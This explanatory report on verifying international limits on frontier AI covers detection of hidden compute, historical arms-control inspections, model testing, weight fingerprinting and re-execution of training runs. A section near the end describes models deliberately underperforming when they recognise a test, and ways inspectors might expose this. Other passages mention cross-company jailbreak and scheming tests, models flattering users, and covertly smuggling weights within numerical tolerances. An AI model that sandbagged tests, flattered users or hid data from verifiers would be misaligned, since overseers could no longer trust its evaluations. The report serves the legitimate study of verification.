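Insiders can reveal a project of any size, and they may know its purpose as well as its location. The United States already pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. In 2018 three whistleblowers shared $83 million for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that these rewards have totalled more than $2 billion since 2010, and suggests that governments might offer asylum to people who report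 secret AI projects and to their families.

Large projects are more likely to leak than small ones. If n people each have a chance p of talking, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose p is one in a thousand per year. With 500 people, the chance that someone talks is 39 per cent in the first year and 92 per cent over five years. With 50 people, the figures are 5 and 22 per cent. Nobody knows the real value of p for an AI project, and the Soviet example below suggests that it can be far smaller.

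### Research that needs few chips

An agreement might restrict research into better algorithms as well as large training runs. Much of this research would be very hard to detect. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a study of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models of 2024. About half of these innovations were developed with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ operations in total. Eight H100s could do that much work in about four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

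A secret team could develop a promising method in an ordinary office but would struggle to prove that it works at a large scale. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations bring their full benefit only at a large scale. To test whether an idea will improve a leading model, researchers eventually need many more chips, which makes them easier to detect.

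For the early stages, Scher recommends watching the people who can advance the most capable models. They are few, plausibly thousands or tens of thousands, and intelligence agencies could follow where they work and whom they hire. Interviews and search warrants would add evidence if the other state agreed to them. Scher also suggests using lie detectors to prompt further investigation, although scientists disagree about whether they are reliable.

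Researchers can also reveal a secret project when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American scientists no longer published papers on nuclear fission, and correctly warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A similar silence would be weaker evidence today, because AI companies already keep many results secret for commercial reasons.

Watching researchers will also reveal less as AI takes over more of their work. A government that can follow a few thousand experts can't follow copies of a model doing similar work on a small cluster. Scher sees one advantage in that people will object less to intrusive monitoring of AI systems than of humans.

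### How far a hidden project could get

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, tried to estimate what a secret project could achieve. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to move almost all AI chips into data centres that both can audit. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, stress that the scenario is a proposal rather than a prediction. A supplement on covert projects covers what happens if China cheats.

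*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a minor contributor to the scenario, gives the supplement's main conclusions. Searchers could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and sales records would lead to many of the others. A military project that used the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The 1.5 per cent is slightly above the supplement's own range. The forecasters estimated, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing if it started a year before the deal. They assumed that both sides were competent and that the United States would not get unambiguous evidence of the diversion.

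American export controls have not come close to this standard. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents to China, about 3 per cent of the world's total. Many of those chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres, which inspectors could find under an agreement. But China would also have chips of its own to hide, so 1.5 per cent looks optimistic unless tracking improves much before the agreement.

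The forecasters expect a secret project to progress slowly because it would have much less computing power. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, ten times today's number, and about half are used for AI research and development. In one version, a secret project has about 500,000, or one two-hundredth of the computing power used for research and development.

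Critics questioned the estimate that such a project would take more than ten years to do what the leading companies would otherwise have done in about one. The estimate depends on how strongly computing limits progress. If the speed of research rises with the square root of computing, a project with a two-hundredth of the chips needs about 14 years to do one year's work. If it rises with the fourth root, the project needs less than four years. Researchers disagree about this relationship, so a range from a few years to several decades seems better justified than a single figure.

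A secret team could also learn from other developers, because companies in the scenario have to publish nearly all their AI research, including any discovery that would help a cheat. The AI Futures Project's answer is to make further progress come mostly from adding monitored chips, which a secret project cannot copy. Some critics reply that a researcher might find an algorithm so efficient that a small cluster would be enough. *Introducing Plan A* similarly accepts that states will no longer be able to check one another once university-sized computers can train a dangerous model, so the aim is to finish the scenario's safety work within a decade or two.

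Other critics think the forecasters worry too much. Hidden chips may wear out within about five years, spies would probably learn of the project, and two governments frightened enough of AI to sign such a treaty might not want to cheat. The last argument is the weakest, because each government could fear AI and still believe that going slightly further than its rival would give it an advantage.

### Weapons programmes that outsiders missed

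Intelligence agencies have looked for secret weapons programmes for decades, and their record includes serious mistakes in both directions.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business, did much of the work. Western agencies had satellite images of some of the buildings, but equipment for making vaccines can also grow pathogens. When anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible.

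Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the Biopreparat institutes, fled to Britain in 1989 and revealed how large the programme was. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992, where he confirmed Pasechnik's account and added to it. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed, and scientists who were finally able to visit Sverdlovsk found that the victims had been downwind of the military site.

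Biopreparat had operated for about 15 years before Pasechnik became its first senior scientist to defect, and it had perhaps 30,000 workers at its height. Even if the average was only half that, they did more than 200,000 person-years of work before he left. At the same rate, a project with 500 people would have only about a 1 per cent chance of a defection in five years. The comparison is rough, since many of Biopreparat's workers did not know what the programme was for and few could travel abroad. AI researchers can usually travel more freely, and foreign companies would be glad to hire them, but a government could stop people on a secret project from travelling.

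Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 also went largely undetected. International inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found nothing wrong, while Iraqi teams worked on a bomb nearby and elsewhere. When the Gulf War began, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, but inspectors later found more than 20.

The inspectors discovered Iraq's secret uranium enrichment programme after the country's defeat, when a UN resolution gave them much wider access. An Iraqi defector described the equipment, and satellite images showed the Iraqis moving large objects. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while guards fired into the air. Iraq had used magnets to enrich uranium, a Manhattan Project method that Western analysts had thought obsolete. Analysts who look only for huge clusters of the newest Nvidia chips could make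 a similar mistake about AI.

### Weapons that did not exist

In the late 1950s many American officials believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviets had launched the first satellite, Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and American spy planes had photographed only part of the country. A 1957 official estimate allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s.

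The first successful American spy satellite returned its film in August 1960. By September 1961, satellites had photographed so much of the Soviet Union that analysts reduced their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was about four. Missiles of that generation needed large launch sites and railway lines, so when good photographs showed few sites, that was strong evidence that there were few missiles. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has no comparable footprint, so failing to find one in photographs is weaker evidence that none exists.

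American intelligence overestimated Iraq's weapons in 2002, partly because it had underestimated them before 1991. In October 2002 a formal assessment stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom American officials had not been able to question properly and who later admitted to lying. Analysts also wrongly concluded that aluminium tubes meant for artillery rockets were parts for uranium centrifuges, although experts at the US Department of Energy disagreed.

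UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections without finding weapons stockpiles. The US government did not accept this as proof that Iraq had none. After the invasion, American-led teams searched the sites, read documents and questioned officials, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles in 1991, mostly in secret.

Defectors told the truth in the Soviet case and in the first Iraqi one, but Curveball did not. A defector wants money, safety or revenge, and may also know what the listener hopes to hear. The best way to check a defector's account is to verify a specific detail independently, as inspectors did with the Iraqi magnets.

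### How much an empty search proves

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a secret project exists after searchers have found nothing. Let P be the probability before the search and d the chance that the search would detect a real project. If the search never raises a false alarm, the new probability is

P(1 − d) ÷ [P(1 − d) + (1 − P)].

The top of the fraction is the chance that a project exists and the search missed it. The bottom adds the chance that there was nothing to find. If Washington starts with a 20 per cent probability that a project exists, a search that had an 80 per cent chance of detecting it but finds nothing lowers that probability to 0.04 ÷ 0.84, or about 5 per cent. With a 30 per cent chance of detection, the probability falls only to about 15 per cent.

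If the chance that a secret site exists is 20 per cent, five searches that find nothing, each with a 30 per cent chance of detecting such a site, would lower it to 4 per cent, but only if the searches were independent. A site that satellites missed in January because it looks like a warehouse will still look like one in June, so searchers gain more from trying a different method than from repeating the same one.

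The size of the site also affects d. A clean satellite search might be good evidence against a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s but almost no evidence against one of 1,000. Before 1991, inspectors in Iraq had a good chance of catching the misuse of declared uranium but hardly any chance of finding an undeclared programme, so their clean reports should not have reassured anyone that no such programme existed. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which a team tries to evade the searchers. These could let governments measure d, which they now have to guess.

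Someone who strongly believes that a state is hiding something can reasonably still believe it after a good search finds nothing. A person who was 90 per cent sure in 2002 that Iraq had hidden weapons, and thought inspections had an 80 per cent chance of finding them, should still have been 64 per cent sure after the inspectors found nothing. That is a large drop, but perhaps not enough to change a policy.

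False alarms require a second calculation. If f is the chance that a search raises an alarm when no project exists, the probability that an alarm is right is

Pd ÷ [Pd + (1 − P)f].

Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a secret American project. Its search detects a real project 80 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is none. The probability that an alarm is correct is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.0475), or about 46 per cent. False alarms slightly outnumber true ones, even though the search is fairly accurate, because secret projects are rare in this example.

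An alarm of this kind warrants a closer look but is a poor reason to retaliate. If a second search with the same accuracy also raises an alarm, the probability rises to 93 per cent, again provided the two searches are independent. Beijing would have to check that the informant who caused the first alarm had not also prompted its satellite analysts to look at the site.

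## Inspecting and testing with the other state's consent

Outside searches can find a data centre, but they reveal almost nothing about the models running inside it. A government needs the other state's permission to examine a model that its developer has not published. That state could agree only to answer questions, or it could let foreign inspectors experiment on its most capable system.

### Six levels of access

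| Access | What a verifier can learn | What the inspected state risks giving away |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | Whether officials understand a danger, and how they say they handle it | Its priorities and the gaps in its defences |
| Queries to a model | How the model behaves on the verifier's own tasks | Ways around its safeguards, and answers a rival could use for distillation |
| Tests on the developer's premises | What an unreleased model can do with its safeguards off | Abilities it wanted to keep secret |
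| Weights and training records | Hidden abilities, and how the developer produced the model | The whole model, if anyone copies the weights, plus data and training methods |
| Interviews with staff | Whether other teams or models exist | Research ideas, and the identities of people a rival could recruit |
| Entry to data centres | The number and type of chips | Weak points in the hardware and in the site's security |

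A state can grant different kinds of access in any order. It might let inspectors into a data centre but refuse to show them any model weights.

Answering questions is the easiest form of cooperation for a state to offer. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that American officials cannot simply believe Chinese counterparts who say they are testing for some danger. But a long conversation often makes clear whether the other side has thought hard about that danger. This is better evidence of competence than of whether the tests are being run, since an official who can explain a test in detail may work for a government that has decided to skip it.

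Anyone can query a model on public sale, as Fangcun did with DeepSeek's. With consent, a tester can go further, for instance by having the developer turn off the safeguards. The American companies Google, Microsoft and xAI have already agreed to give their own government's testing center models with few or no guardrails.

Even unlimited queries may miss risks that don't show in a model's answers, which is why Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that outside testers need to study its internals. Tlaie's think tank, Pour Demain in Brussels, has designed a way to do this without handing over the weights. The test runs in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor designed to stop the machine's operator from reading its contents. According to Tinfoil (2026), the company whose enclave product the project uses, an auditor could record the model's internal activity and alter it to see how the behaviour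 changes, while other controls limit what data leaves.

Inspectors can test training records in a similar way. EleutherAI, a research group, let outsiders investigate a private training dataset without seeing proprietary or sensitive information. A government could use this method to check a claim that a developer had removed papers on dangerous pathogens from its training data.

Interviews can reveal things that no file contains, but only if staff feel free to talk. When UN inspectors asked to see Iraqi scientists in private in the winter of 2002–3, the scientists at first insisted on having an Iraqi official present. Interviews could also expose unpublished methods, because a senior AI researcher knows them and could give one away while answering an innocent question.

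Data-centre visits have the same drawback. Inspectors sent to count chips could also learn about the hardware's vulnerabilities and the site's security systems, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage, grades audits by the level of assurance they provide, from limited to very high. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* explains that higher grades require more access and a more thorough assessment. But access only helps if testers can be sure what they are testing.

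### Hiding the questions and the weights

Both sides have something to hide during a test: the developer its weights, and the tester its questions.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind described a pilot that protected both the model and the test questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own questions. OpenMined, which makes the software that coordinated the evaluation, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that each party submitted its confidential material to enclaves on Google's cloud, which ran the test without showing the evaluators the model.

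The pilot shows that the method works between parties on good terms. Flash-Lite is a small model that was already on sale, so Google risked little. The test also ran in Google's data centres. A government testing a rival's model in the rival's data centres would worry that the rival's engineers, with physical access to the chips and help from an intelligence agency, could break into the enclave. The enclave proves what it is running by signing a statement with a key built into the chip, so the government would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Beijing, for example, would have good reason to doubt a signature from an American chip.

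### Is it the right model?

Inspectors who test a model and find it harmless still need to know that the state is using that model and not another, and that the state doesn't have a stronger one.

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short number calculated from a file, and it helps with the first part. The widely used SHA-256 method has about 10⁷⁷ possible results. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

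The developer would hand over a fingerprint of the model's weights before learning what the test contained. The machine running the test would then calculate the fingerprint of the weights it had loaded, and inspectors would later repeat the calculation on servers chosen at random. If 1 per cent of the servers were running a different model, checking 300 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

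This only works if the inspectors can trust the machine doing the calculation. A rigged server could report the expected number no matter which model it was running, so inspectors would need an enclave or equipment of their own. Visits would also have to be unannounced, or the operator could load the approved model just before the inspectors arrived.

Fingerprints would also cause problems for honest developers. Z.ai appeared to serve its users a compressed version of GLM-5.2, and a compressed copy has a different fingerprint from the original even if it behaves almost identically. Inspectors would have to test both versions or watch the developer compress the original. A company that updates its model every week would need a quick way to decide which updates require a new test.

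Weights are also only part of a working system. The same weights can do more with better software tools, different instructions or more time to work on a problem. A useful test record would therefore identify the weights, tools, instructions and time allowed, and would be dated and signed.

No fingerprint can show that a stronger model doesn't exist, but inspectors can narrow the possibilities by accounting for how the developer used its chips. The site with 100,000 H100s discussed earlier could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the developer can show that declared work used 90 per cent of that, at most 3 × 10²⁵ operations remain for a secret run. That is too little to train a rival to the largest models from scratch, but it might be enough to teach an existing model a dangerous skill. The calculation depends on devices or records that show what the chips were doing, and it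 leaves out any chips at undeclared sites. Interviews might reveal a stronger model that the calculation misses, because the people who built it would know about it.

### What nuclear inspectors' tools offer

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has spent decades checking whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 of the agency's tools. Krawec considered how technically difficult each tool would be, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could start.

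Krawec rates a database of public information as highly feasible. The IAEA's version collects news, company statements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day and labels them by country and facility. Analysts then correct the labels. A research group could build a similar database for AI without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's databases already cover chips and data centres.

Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can give the IAEA more information than the rules require, such as details of uranium ore shipments, or report monthly when only yearly reports are required. AI developers already publish "system cards" describing new models and could add incident reports or the detailed results of attempts to make a model misbehave, but they can stop at any time.

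Krawec explains three ratings in detail and gives the lowest to a compulsory inventory. Nuclear facilities have to list all their material by type, quantity, form and location, and the IAEA compares the list with its own measurements. An AI company would list its chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems in a confidential report, but no international body has the power to demand such a report.

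These ratings measure how easy each tool would be to introduce. The easiest tool adds the least to what outsiders can already find out, and the inventory would add the most. The inventory suits chips better than models, because a missing chip leaves a gap in the accounts, as a missing kilogram of uranium does, whereas someone can copy a model's weights without removing the original.

Krawec thinks the IAEA works because it compares what states declare, what inspectors find, and what comes from other sources. In Iraq before 1991, inspectors had little information beyond the declared material.

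### Why nobody demands a challenge inspection

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala, Sweden, draws on a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms-control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Agreements among many states used inspectors from an international organisation in 47 per cent of cases.

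Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, one pair of inspections lasted 13 years. Thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This arrangement is the closer precedent for an agreement between only the United States and China. For a treaty with many members, Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer a new international body, partly because states would find it harder to dismiss its findings as political.

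Their proposal, published in 2026, borrows its organisation from the chemical-weapons inspectorate and its technical design from the nuclear test-ban treaty, which has a worldwide network of 337 monitoring facilities. A similar network for AI would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and activity on cloud services. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and inspect other sites when the network detected something odd or a member state asked.

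The proposal also changes how challenge inspections begin. A state demands one when it suspects another of cheating. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed them since 1997, but no member requested one in its first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that states don't use this right when a great power backs the suspected violator. An accuser also risks finding nothing, exposing its spies, or facing a challenge in return. The United States and China are great powers, so a smaller country would be at least as reluctant to accuse either of them.

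Under the proposal, an unusual pattern of computing would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to make an accusation. This solves the diplomatic problem but makes the technical one harder, because every false alarm would lead to an inspection. If the network checked 500 sites every month and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them each time, inspectors would make 60 unnecessary visits a year. The chemical-weapons body has only about 100 inspectors for all its work. A less sensitive trigger would reduce false alarms but miss more cheating.

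Inspectors would also need to get in quickly. Under the chemical convention, a challenged state can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. That is little time to clean up a chemical plant, but plenty to copy a model's weights elsewhere and delete the originals. The test-ban treaty is an even less proven precedent for inspections. Its sensors are running, but no state can demand a visit until the treaty enters into force.

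Staffing would also be difficult. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The chemical-weapons body also limits its inspectors to seven years of service, and already loses expertise as a result. AI inspectors would have a harder judgement to make than chemical inspectors, because sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or one that writes cyberweapons.

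### Joint tests so far

The work of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest thing governments have to regular joint testing. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (UK AISI, 2026).

The network held its first joint exercise in November 2024. The second, described in the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third tested AI agents. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a group led by Singapore gave agents about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Mandarin, to see whether they would leak sensitive information or assist fraud.

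The group also had two AI models mark the results. Their marks differed from those of human markers about 23 and 28 per cent of the time, and were more lenient in most languages. Two governments that used an AI judge to save money could therefore wrongly agree that a model was safe.

These exercises were meant to improve testing methods. The organisers kept the models anonymous and nobody had a safety claim to defend, so the results are weak evidence of how well the methods would work against a state that wanted to deceive the testers. Members also have their own interests. NIST (2026) wrote that the American centre would use the network's discussions to advocate for both good measurement and US interests.

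China is not a member of the network, and no Chinese institute is among the named participants in the second and third exercises. The British-American test of Kimi K3 involved a Chinese model but no Chinese tester. A Chinese developer could still have a private arrangement with a foreign tester. The third exercise included two anonymous open-source models, either of which could have been Chinese. Chinese experts have joined other kinds of international work, including a scientific report on AI safety that involved 30 countries in 2024.

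Two American rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI, have gone further by running their own safety tests on each other's public models. They announced the tests on 27 August 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. OpenAI tried to get around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude models and looked for signs of scheming. Anthropic found that every model tested except OpenAI's o3 tended to flatter users to some degree. Although both companies were willing, Anthropic did not test GPT-5, OpenAI's newest release, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

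In 2026 the two companies nearly made a more formal arrangement, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported. 华尔街见闻's Chinese summary of that report, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the terms. The agreement would have been legally binding and would have let each company query the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones. Each promised not to keep the other's data.

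The deal reached the contract stage and then collapsed for reasons that neither company has made public. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, offers two plausible guesses. A tester could use the tested model's answers for distillation, and a company that released a model despite a competitor's written warning would risk lawsuits.

Anthropic and OpenAI work under the same laws, could have sued each other for breach of contract, and had done something similar once before. An American and a Chinese laboratory would have none of these advantages. But their governments could order them to take part, whereas nobody ordered Anthropic and OpenAI to.

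### Which safety work rivals can share

Two states have to share some technical knowledge before they can test each other's models, and this could make a rival's AI more dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks: joint work might advance AI everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

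Bucknall and colleagues judge research on verification methods to be among the safer areas for rival states to cooperate on, because a way to prove how much computing a training run used does not improve the model. Agreements can also limit what checks reveal, as the Open Skies Treaty did by allowing surveillance flights only with certified cameras of a fixed resolution. However, a state that helped to design a verification device could later use a back door in it to fake compliance. To reduce this risk, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the technology in the open and paying people to find flaws.

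Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, also carry little risk because they consist mostly of what both sides already know. States may still try to shape them to their own advantage.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because computers provided for safety research can also train dangerous models. General testing software is an exception, and Britain and Singapore already publish theirs.

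Evaluations are difficult because a good test of a dangerous ability often includes techniques for bringing that ability out. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers then built the instruction into their products. A weapons programme can also use its score on the test as a target to improve on.

The work that verification needs most is among the hardest to share. Sheehan is more hopeful and calls exchanges on how to test for dangerous abilities "delicate but doable". In this view, a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable is worth giving even to an adversary. The two positions are compatible if states choose carefully which subjects to exchange work on. A test of whether a model obeys an order to shut down gives a rival no information about making a pathogen,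 so loss of control is a better place to start than biological weapons. For more sensitive subjects, double-blind testing would let each side use its own questions without sharing them.

### When a test understates what a model can do

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not bring it out. In the network's third exercise, UK AISI and its partners found faults in the simulated computers for 13 to 40 per cent of the hacking tasks the models failed. These tasks could still be solved another way, and a more capable model would probably have solved more of them. If a model passed 50 of 100 tasks and faults affected 40 per cent of its failures, it could have scored up to 70 without them.

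Testers can correct much of this. The exercise's organisers recommend reading the full record of each attempt and first trying different settings on a few tasks. They also advise setting a model's limits high enough that raising them further would make no difference. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes, but the organisers warn that a more capable model might have made better use of the higher limit.

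Deliberate failure is harder to deal with because better settings would not help. A developer could train a model to do badly whenever a question looks like a test, and a model that recognises a test might hold back without being told to.

Access to the weights might help inspectors tell whether a model had scored below its true ability on tests. They could train a copy of the model briefly on correct answers. If its score jumped after a handful of examples, it probably had the ability all along, although a model that learns quickly might improve as much. Inspectors could also look for odd patterns, such as a model that solves hard problems but fails easy ones of the same kind. The inspected state would have to let foreigners make a copy of its model more dangerous for a few hours, and it would want proof that they had deleted the copy afterwards.

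A simpler approach is to treat only successes as proof of what a model can do. States that considered a score of 70 dangerous could set the permitted maximum at 50 to allow for ordinary testing errors, but that margin would not protect them against a model trained to fail.

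## Checking how declared computers are used

Even thorough tests of a model do not show inspectors what else its developer's computers are used for. A state that promises to train no models above a certain size, or to run only models that have passed agreed tests, needs a way to show what its chips have computed. It will also want to keep its models, data and code secret.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to do both, and many later designs build on it. During training, the developer records the data in the order it was used, the settings, and "checkpoints", which are copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. The developer gives the verifier only cryptographic fingerprints of these records, which hide the contents but would expose any later change. The verifier then picks random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, a computer that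 both sides trust starts from the earlier checkpoint and repeats the training on the recorded data. If the records are accurate, the result should match the later checkpoint.

This is re-execution. Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier repeats only a sample.

To tie the records to real chips, Shavit wanted each chip's built-in software to save a fingerprint of its share of the weights at random moments, about once every ten days. The developer would have to produce a training record that explained each fingerprint, and inspectors would examine randomly chosen chips to check for tampering. Shavit calculated that 232,000 chip inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching any run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end, anywhere in the world. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than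 the nuclear agency's 280 inspectors in 2021. The calculation allowed for 30 million H100-equivalents, more than the roughly 20 million in Epoch AI's 2026 count. Catching runs a tenth of that size would take about ten times as many inspections.

### How many segments to repeat

Suppose a developer falsifies a share f of the segments between checkpoints. If the verifier repeats n segments chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is

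1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

As with random checks of servers, 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance of catching a developer who falsifies 1 per cent of the segments. If only 0.1 per cent are false, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks.

The number of checks does not depend on how many segments there are. If the developer divides a run into 10,000 segments, 300 checks repeat 3 per cent of the training. With 100,000 shorter segments, they repeat only 0.3 per cent, but the developer has to store more checkpoints, each of which may take up a terabyte or more.

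Large violations are easy to catch this way. The site with 100,000 H100s from earlier sections could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. To hide a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the owner would have to misdescribe a tenth of the site's work over that period, and 29 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding some of it. Fine-tuning a finished model is easier to hide because it typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used for the original training (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

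The formula applies when repeating a false segment always exposes it. If repeating it exposed it only half the time, the verifier would need about twice as many checks.

A state could also cheat by joining the first half of one training run to the second half of another and presenting them as a single run. Every segment would be genuine except the one at the join, so 300 random checks among 10,000 segments would have a 3 per cent chance of finding that segment. Baker and colleagues suggest also running a quick test on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

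### What re-execution depends on

The developer has to hand over its fingerprints before it learns which segments the verifier will check. Otherwise it could prepare honest-looking records for only those segments. Shavit suggests that developers also commit to their data and settings before training begins, which would make it much harder to invent a training history that ends at the right weights. Developers can't commit to the data in advance when a model produces its own training data along the way, as in some reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its attempts at a task.

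Even with an early commitment, a developer might submit "training" code that only loads finished weights hidden in the data. Researchers had already found ways to fool an early version of re-execution when Shavit wrote, and the paper left the search for a provably secure version to others. Verifiers could keep some of their tests secret so that a cheating developer would not know exactly which tests it had to pass.

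Both sides also need somewhere to do the repeat run. Baker and colleagues describe a small cluster with no outside connection. The verifier supplies and guards the chips, and the developer controls what information leaves the building, which might be only "pass" or "fail". To repeat a Chinese run exactly, American verifiers might need Huawei chips that they suspect have back doors. They could instead ask the developer to convert its code to run on chips they trust, but the results would match only approximately.

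Identical code can give slightly different results because computers round their answers. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it rounds down both times and gets 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. AI chips add up billions of numbers, and the order can change with the software or the type of chip. Small differences accumulate over a training run.

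Checks that repeat a computation usually allow small differences between the new results and the recorded ones. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which is about companies that pay others to fine-tune and run models, uses fingerprints to confirm that nobody has altered the records and allows a small numerical tolerance in the comparison.

A cheat could hide information within that tolerance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that each token of a model's output could secretly carry about a tenth of a bit. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

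For models that are answering users, verifiers may not need to allow for any differences in results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that two widely used programs for running models gave bit-for-bit identical results whenever the type of chip, the software, the number format and the number of requests processed together were the same, except with certain software routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Most of the conditions that must match rarely change, so the operator would have to record only one extra number each time the model ran.

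Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduced the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. A verifier could use it to check an answer without owning or trusting the other side's chips. This would be practical only for small samples, since an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that imitating AI chips costs around 10,000 times as much as using them. The results cover models answering users, not models being trained.

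### Six sources of evidence

Re-execution can confirm that declared work took place, but it can't rule out other work on the same chips. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification that together address both declared and undeclared work. Each could in principle check compliance by itself, although the sensors need re-execution to confirm that the declared work was real.

| Layer | What it measures | Whom the verifier has to trust | How it could fail | Readiness |
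|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code, data and models that each chip used | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Stolen keys, design flaws, tampering | Basic versions on sale, but not secure against a state |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The makers of the taps and of the cluster that analyses the data | Encrypted traffic, links without taps | Some parts exist; analysis methods unfinished |
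| Physical sensors | Power use, temperature, electromagnetic signals | The makers of the sensors and of the cluster that repeats the work | Wasteful code that disguises extra work | Early laboratory tests |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Staff who come forward | A small, loyal team | Could start soon |
| Interviews | What staff reveal when questioned | The interviewers' judgement | Well-rehearsed lies | Could start soon |
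| National intelligence | Messages, computer systems and human sources | The verifier's own agencies | Counter-intelligence, false informants | Already in use |

### Security inside the chip

Security features inside the chip offer the most complete view of how it is used. A chip with "secure boot" will not start unless its basic software carries an approved digital signature. That software could log the chip's work and sign a certificate stating that a particular model was produced from particular code and data.

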